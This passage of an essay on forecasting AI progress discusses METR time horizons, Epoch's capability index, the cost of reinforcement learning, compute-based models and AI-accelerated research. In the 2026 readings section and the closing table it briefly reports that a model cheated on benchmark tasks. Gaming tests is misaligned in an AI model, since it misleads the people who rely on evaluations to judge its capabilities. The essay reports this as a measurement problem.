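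The doubling times are also more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how both would change if the human completion times were wrong, including because METR leaves out failed attempts. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every test. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently off by as much as two people's times usually differ.

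#### The readings for 2026

In 2026 METR's tasks started to become too easy to measure the best models. Only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned in May that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

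If the lowest figure is right, the horizon doubled in about 7 months, measured from Opus 4.5, which matches the old pace. If the middle figure is right, it doubled every 2 months. So METR's data up to the summer of 2026 are compatible with either a sharp slowdown or a further acceleration.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

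### How general was the speed-up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to four measures and judges each curve by how well it predicts later models' results. The ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests show strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth measure, WeirdML, does not, and a single straight line fits its results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine learning code without outside tools. It may show no acceleration because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. However, only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models, so a change in the rate of progress would be hard to detect.

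The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where reinforcement learning works best. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas, but very different time horizons.

Models have done less well on tasks that need judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top the ECI.

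*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind. The acceleration in both measures could therefore be an artefact they share. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

Scores on individual tests can partly check whether progress slowed, because each test's questions stay the same. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%. The model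 has also helped solve mathematical problems that had been open for years.

Developers had eight months to prepare for ARC-AGI-3, so the rise overstates how much models improved in general. But the choice of scale can't explain a rise from 1% to 79%. These results make it very unlikely that recent progress is an artefact, but they provide little evidence about 2024, when, according to Epoch, the acceleration happened.

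### Ord's argument about cost

Toby Ord argues that even if reasoning models brought a real acceleration, the method developers used to achieve it soon becomes very expensive. In *How well does RL scale?*, he compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on a mathematics competition. Letting the finished model reason about a hundred times as long raised its score from about 20% to about 80%. Using about a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore improves the score about as much as letting the model reason three times as long.

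Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation, which takes about a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning gives the model much less feedback. The model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, while in pretraining it gets a correction on every token.

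The first increases were cheap because post-training started at only about 1% of pretraining compute. From there, two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning merely double the total bill, but two more multiply it by about 50. xAI had perhaps used up the cheap part by July 2025, since a slide from its launch of Grok 4 implied that reinforcement learning had taken as much compute as pretraining. (Epoch thinks the true share was lower.)

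Longer reasoning avoids the one-time cost of training a better base model, but it adds to the cost of every question. A model that reasons a hundred times as long costs about a hundred times as much per question.

#### Replies to Ord

At first, reinforcement learning improved models a lot for little added compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and Epoch's figures imply that the reasoning training added about 18% to V3's compute. R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI, about as much as non-reasoning models gained in a year. This is consistent with Ord's argument, which is about what happens after these small early increases in compute.

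If he is right, progress should have slowed once reinforcement learning took a large share of training budgets, perhaps from the middle of 2025, but it didn't. The highest score measured by Epoch AI rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting text before 2026, so they can't explain OpenAI's pace in 2025. Better base models could explain some of the progress in 2026, when returns to reinforcement learning may have fallen just as better pretraining made up for the loss.

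Any given level of capability also gets cheaper over time, even as the best model gets more expensive to run. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 146.3 in March 2026, less than a point below what o3 had scored eleven months earlier. There is also more hardware to run long reasoning on. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that continued and the number of users stayed the same, each user could have a hundred times as much reasoning in about three years.

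The evidence better supports Ord's point about the cost of each use. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick answers, scores 143.6. If we extend Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models to the month Instant was released, we get about 143. This is only one model, and the two versions may differ in more than how long they reason. But progress seems to have continued at the old rate for people who want immediate answers, and to have been faster for those willing to pay and wait.

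### A single jump or a lasting pace?

Epoch AI finds that reasoning models brought an immediate jump in capabilities, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as the old one. On Epoch's trend lines, the jump in September 2024 is about 4.7 points, or nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the reasoning trend was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and the steeper trend accounts for the rest.

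The steeper trend could still be temporary if it depended on cheap increases in reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year* takes this view. It finds that time horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, or grown roughly tenfold a year, and outlines a possible return to 7-month doublings by the end of 2026. METR's measurements are too uncertain to test for such a slowdown. The ECI showed no sign of one up to June, by which point the record score had been rising at the faster rate for 21 months.

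There was also no second leap. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Before 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that huge increases in reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour time horizons by summer 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

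A method that was going to run out quickly would probably be yielding smaller gains by now. But 21 months is a short record, and several other things were also improving in the last few of those months. It seems more likely than not that some of the pace comes from sources that can last, such as better algorithms and more chips, but nobody can yet say how much.

### Progress at a constant size

The record-holding models are poor evidence about size, because outsiders can only estimate how large they are. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their parameter counts, and each company kept its main model at one size for a while before enlarging it. Here are their gains on the ECI:

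| Models | Period | Total parameters | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | December 2024 to December 2025 | 685 billion | 13.4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro | December 2025 to April 2026 | 685 billion to 1.6 trillion | 2.8 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 to K2.5 | July 2025 to January 2026 | 1 trillion | 7.6 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 to K3 | January to July 2026 | 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion | 9.1 | 20 |

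Both companies' models improved as fast as the frontier while staying the same size. This is about as direct an answer as the public data allow, and it means that a flat parameter count doesn't show that capabilities have stalled.

However, about half of DeepSeek's gain at constant size came from the switch to reasoning. After the switch, its models improved by only about 8 points a year, from R1 to V3.2. Kimi's models also improved more slowly after the switch, at about 9 points a year from K2 Thinking to K2.5. These rates are rough because each score is uncertain by a point or two either way, but they leave open the possibility that keeping size flat slows progress.

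Progress after the companies enlarged their models is harder to interpret. Moonshot's sped up, while DeepSeek's slowed down. But in August DeepSeek updated V4-Pro, and the new version scored 5.9 points higher than the April one. If the update didn't change the model's size, the larger model was capable of more than its first release suggested, and DeepSeek needed a few more months of training to reach that performance.

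GPT-4.5 outperformed GPT-4o without any reasoning training, which is another reason not to dismiss the effect of size. The largest gains of 2026 also came while the leading closed models were apparently growing again. Progress might have been just as fast if they had stayed the same size, but no leading company seems to have tried that.

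## What should each indicator do to a forecast?

Flat model sizes were weak evidence that scaling had stalled, and growing investment was weak evidence that it hadn't. Anyone who took the flat sizes as proof of a stall made a bad forecast, because AI capabilities kept improving while sizes were flat.

### Combining weak evidence

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that returns to scaling have collapsed. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) If returns have collapsed, the probability of a pause in model size is 90%. If returns are normal, it is still 60%, because inference costs and chip shortages also keep models small. By Bayes' rule, seeing the pause multiplies the odds of a collapse by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the forecaster's probability from 10% to about 14%.

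The forecaster then learns that capex is still growing. Suppose this has a probability of 0.9 if returns are normal and 0.7 if they have collapsed. The second probability is still high because companies have signed contracts and need chips to serve customers. This observation multiplies the odds of a collapse by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Together, the two observations multiply the odds by about 1.17, which brings the forecast to 11.5%, close to where it started.

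Multiplying the two factors is right only if, once we know whether returns have collapsed, seeing a pause doesn't change how likely capex growth is. This probably isn't true. A surge in customer demand gives developers a reason to keep models small and cheap to run, and gives cloud companies a reason to build data centres. The two observations will therefore often occur together when returns are normal, which makes the pair weaker evidence of a collapse. With the four probabilities above, the combined factor could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4, depending on how the observations are related, which would put the forecast between 10% and 13.5%.

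Counting the same evidence repeatedly is a worse mistake. When capex rises for three years, much of the third year's spending follows from contracts that companies signed in the first two. Treating each year as independent evidence would cut the odds of a collapse by more than half (0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47), which is too much. Ten articles about the same flat parameter counts are also one piece of evidence.

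A direct test should change the forecast far more. Suppose a developer trains a much larger model and its prediction error matches the scaling law's prediction, as GPT-4.5's roughly did. If that result has a probability of 0.8 when returns are normal and 0.1 when they have collapsed, it divides the odds of a collapse by eight, which lowers the forecaster's probability from 11.5% to 1.6%.

Some indicators also matter because they measure causes of progress. If a developer ran out of money, its R&D compute would stop growing and its models would improve more slowly, even though this would not be evidence about returns. Forecasting this effect requires a model of how compute affects capability.

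### A forecast tied to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built such a model for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. It starts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute a developer uses for experiments, λ measures the benefit of additional experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for researchers, on the assumption that compute is what limits research.

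Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, so in the long run:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, the time horizon then grows as follows:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

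Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ must have been constant too. If so, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the training compute lengthens the time horizon 2.8-fold if algorithms don't change. If compute for experiments also grows tenfold, algorithms eventually become about nine times as efficient, and the time horizon grows 7.7-fold in total. A compute slowdown therefore slows the growth of the time horizon through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

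#### The supporting experiment

If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and also measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

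A single slope fitted both families fairly well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. It explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama on the same text, which left the larger ones with less text per parameter. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

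Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are not much evidence. A curve that flattens at the top also fits slightly better than a straight line. If compute growth slows, AI would reach one-week tasks at 50% reliability two years later under the straight line and seven years later under the flattening curve.

#### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's future compute from the company's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, assuming that chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend in time horizons continues. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than that trend suggests.

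A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone ten doublings away arrives almost three years late, and one fifteen doublings away arrives almost six years late.

### Does the model fit recent data?

In the model, the time horizon grows at a constant rate, but actual growth has sped up. Since 2023, METR has measured a doubling every 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year.

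OpenAI's R&D compute doesn't seem to have sped up to match. OpenAI spent around twice as much on it in 2025 as in 2024, which bought perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as much computation because chips got cheaper. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues collected for OpenAI, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. The model would therefore predict that the time horizon grew about threefold that year, but it grew more than twice as much.

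GPT-5 is a harder case. OpenAI trained it with about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4.5, so the share of R&D compute that went into the final run did not stay constant. A more general version of the forecasting model treats training and experiments separately. If compute for experiments grew 2.5-fold between the two models, that version predicts a time horizon about 30% shorter for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was clearly more capable.

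The switch to reasoning models could explain both failures. It improved capabilities a great deal for little compute, and a formula for steady long-run growth does not account for such a jump. If the switch was a one-off, the old proportion between compute and time horizon may return. METR's figures for 2026 are too uncertain to show whether it has.

The most questionable assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model is the omission of researchers. They acknowledge that software progress therefore cannot sustain itself in the model, because better AI researchers would still have to wait for compute. In an appendix, they add human researchers, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

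The change is larger if AI systems also count as researchers. If R&D compute and effective research labour (people plus AI help) both tripled every year, and the appendix's other numbers stayed the same, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by only about a third. The seven-year delay is therefore better read as the outcome if AI contributes little to AI research.

### Longer waits for bigger data centres

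Whitfill and colleagues took their compute slowdown from one company's projections. Epoch AI gives a more general reason to expect a slowdown, which is that larger investments lengthen the lead time between planning a model and releasing it. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year to that lead time.

If investors scale up in steps, longer lead times slow growth because investors must wait longer to see what each step earns. In 2025, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expects it to reach that level around 2035.

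The delay is five years, even though going from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two tenfold increases, because delays accumulate. If a 2.2-fold increase takes one year now, and each such increase adds about four months to the lead time of the next, the steps take 1, 1.3, 1.7, 2 and 2.4 years. A developer that started in mid-2025 would reach a trillion dollars near the end of 2034. Epoch acknowledges that the effect could be about half as large, in which case the same calculation gives late 2032.

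#### Why final runs could keep growing

The argument applies to all of a developer's compute. In 2025, Epoch expected that the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could give them a larger share of that compute.

OpenAI used roughly 8% of its R&D compute for GPT-4.5's final run. If a developer starts from that share, and its compute stock grows 2.2-fold a year while the compute for its final runs grows fivefold, the share reaches 18% after one year and 41% after two. The share can't rise much further without crowding out experiments. A developer starting from GPT-5's share of about 1% could sustain the same growth for almost five years.

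A rapid rise in final-run compute could therefore hide a slowdown in total compute. It could even slow later progress, because developers who give up experiments lose chances to find better algorithms.

#### Have investors waited?

There is little sign of the slowdown so far. Anthropic's spending on compute has recently been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch started from. This isn't strong evidence against Epoch's forecast, since much of the compute developers used in 2026 comes from decisions made in 2024 and 2025.

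The new commitments are a bigger problem for the argument. Five large technology companies have promised more than $3 trillion in future spending long before anyone can know what the data centres will earn, so they are evidently not waiting for the results of each step. A slowdown still seems likely, because power plants and chip factories take years to build no matter how much money a company has. But it may come later than Epoch's calculation suggests.

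### Forecasts in which software outruns compute

Other forecasters also expect compute to slow down around 2030, but they don't expect AI progress to slow down with it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, is a good example because its central equation is so close to that of Whitfill and colleagues:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

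S is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute, L is human research labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much human labour when AI does half of all tasks, and 100 times as much when AI does 99%. If α were zero, labour would drop out and the equation would have the same form as the one for algorithms in the earlier model.

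Automation rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency, grows. In the middle of METR's assumed range, going from 50% automation to 73% takes about 17 times as much effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% takes between four and five increases of that size. METR assumes that at the start of 2026 compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, each 17-fold increase takes 13 months, and going from 50% to 99% takes about five years.

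In METR's model, compute growth falls to twofold in 2030 and declines further after that. The model's median date for 99% automation is still 2032, because most of the necessary growth happens before the slowdown starts to matter.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast software is improving, which nobody knows well. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 37. Bengio and colleagues report that studies are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. If software efficiency only doubled each year, the same increases in effective compute would take about eight years, even if compute growth didn't slow.

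Compute also remains important in this model. With typical exponents (0.2 for labour and 0.7 for compute), raising automation from 50% to 99% speeds up software progress 2.2-fold, while increasing compute tenfold speeds it up fivefold.

#### Faster progress with slower compute

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe two scenarios for the next decade. Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year in both, well below its recent 4.5-fold. The scenarios differ in whether AI improves AI software fast enough for the process to feed itself:

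| | Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | × 4.5 | × 3 | × 13.5 |
| No feedback loop | × 2.5 | × 2 | × 5 |
| Software feedback loop | × 2.5 | × 8 | × 20 |

Compute slows by the same amount in both scenarios, but progress slows in one and speeds up in the other, so a forecaster who looked only at compute could not tell the scenarios apart.

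The loop sustains itself only if each improvement helps enough in finding the next one. If AI systems build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors manage only a 1.5-fold improvement in turn, progress speeds up briefly and then fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is roughly an even chance that a loop would bring accelerating progress.

Critics reply that more researchers help little without compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this argument with an economic formula in which ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

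The limit depends strongly on ρ. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the limit is 32 times the current pace when ρ is −0.2, 4 times at −0.5 and 2 times at −1. At zero there is no limit. A 32-fold speed-up is so large that software could still outrun compute for a while despite the bottleneck. A twofold limit would give something like the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts it down for slower growth in compute and up for automated research. It treats research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, separately from coding, because once AI can write all the code, compute for experiments becomes the main limit. An AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, so it can speed up progress without more compute. In some of the model's simulations, AI goes from matching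 the best human researchers to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades until more compute is available.

#### How much is AI speeding up research now?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity.

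Kwa (2026) estimates how much this increases research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, producing eight times as much code makes them about √8, or 2.8, times as productive. But AI-written code may be longer than necessary, and some of it is barely useful. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

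Research also needs compute, so the whole process speeds up less than the researchers do. By Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa applies, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Tripling compute, which Kwa says is happening every year, multiplies the speed by another 1.6. By this estimate, all of AI's help so far has sped up research slightly more than one year's growth in compute does.

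But AI's contribution is growing quickly. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and eight times by mid-2026. Under Kwa's square-root rule, productivity rose from 1.6 to 2.8 times its old level in that half-year. Even if that overstates the change, effective research labour is probably growing much faster than the 1.6-fold a year that Whitfill and colleagues assumed for staff.

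OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar shift. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

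#### From coding uplift to a date

In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI Futures model, published a simple way to turn such data into a date. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Daniel, one of the forecasters, put the uplift at 2 and estimated that the part above 1 doubles every five months. At an uplift of 20, a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its coding AI. To reach that level, the part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and would put the date in spring 2028.

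The starting value is very uncertain. Using Daniel's lower bound for the uplift, 1.04, would move the date to early 2030. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so surveys of a company's own staff are a weak basis for a forecast.

The simple version also has no term for compute. It extends a trend from years when compute grew very fast, so it implicitly assumes that this growth will continue. The group's full model includes compute and gives similar dates. The group's forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so delays for safety would make the dates later.

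Forecasters have recently moved their dates for AI automation earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Respondents to a survey that Bengio and colleagues describe were more cautious. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Skilled general forecasters gave a median of 8%.

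The evidence from 2026 suggests that progress still depends on compute, but less closely than before. If R&D compute started to grow half as fast, a forecaster could reasonably expect progress to slow by perhaps a third. A forecaster who is confident in a software feedback loop should expect a smaller slowdown, and one who thinks experiments are the bottleneck should expect a slowdown close to a half.

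### How to read a slowdown

The reason for a slowdown often matters more than its size. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons, the number of chips it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. An outsider who saw only the drop might have concluded that OpenAI was losing interest in its largest models, and the restriction would not have been visible in total compute. A delay like this should push forecasts back by roughly its own length without changing estimates of returns.

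Forecasters also have to allow for delays in the data. An open-weight model's parameter count is available on the day of release, while OpenAI published its base models' prediction errors up to four years after the models came out. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon and sometimes skips a model. Its May 2026 update had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If METR's chart shows no new record, the reason may therefore be that METR hasn't measured the best model yet.

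The last column below applies when one indicator slows while the others continue as before, and nobody has announced a reason such as a safety delay.

| Indicator | What it tracks | Delay | What can distort it | What a slowdown should do to a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Roughly, how much a model knows (total) and what each token costs (active) | None for open-weight models; closed models need outside estimates | Sparse designs, distillation, inference costs, unreleased models | Almost nothing |
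| Final-run compute | The size of one released model's training run | Usually months, through outside estimates | Shifts towards experiments or post-training; one company setting the record | Slightly slower progress, mainly if it lasts several years |
| R&D compute | Capacity for experiments and training together | Up to a year, through company accounts and press reports | Chip prices, accounting rules, failed runs | Slower progress within a year or so, but less than in proportion |
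| Capex | Future computing capacity for all uses | Weeks for the figures, but the decisions may be one to three years old | Buildings, leases, old contracts, customer demand | Little change for about two years, then slower progress |
| Base-model error | How well a model predicts text before post-training | Irregular, up to four years | New tokenizers, training text that resembles the test, better data and algorithms | Much slower progress from pretraining if a far larger run misses the predicted curve; otherwise a small change |
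| Capability measures | What models can do | Weeks to months after release | Tests that become too easy, training for the test, cheating, unmeasured models | The largest move towards slower progress, if several measures agree for a year |
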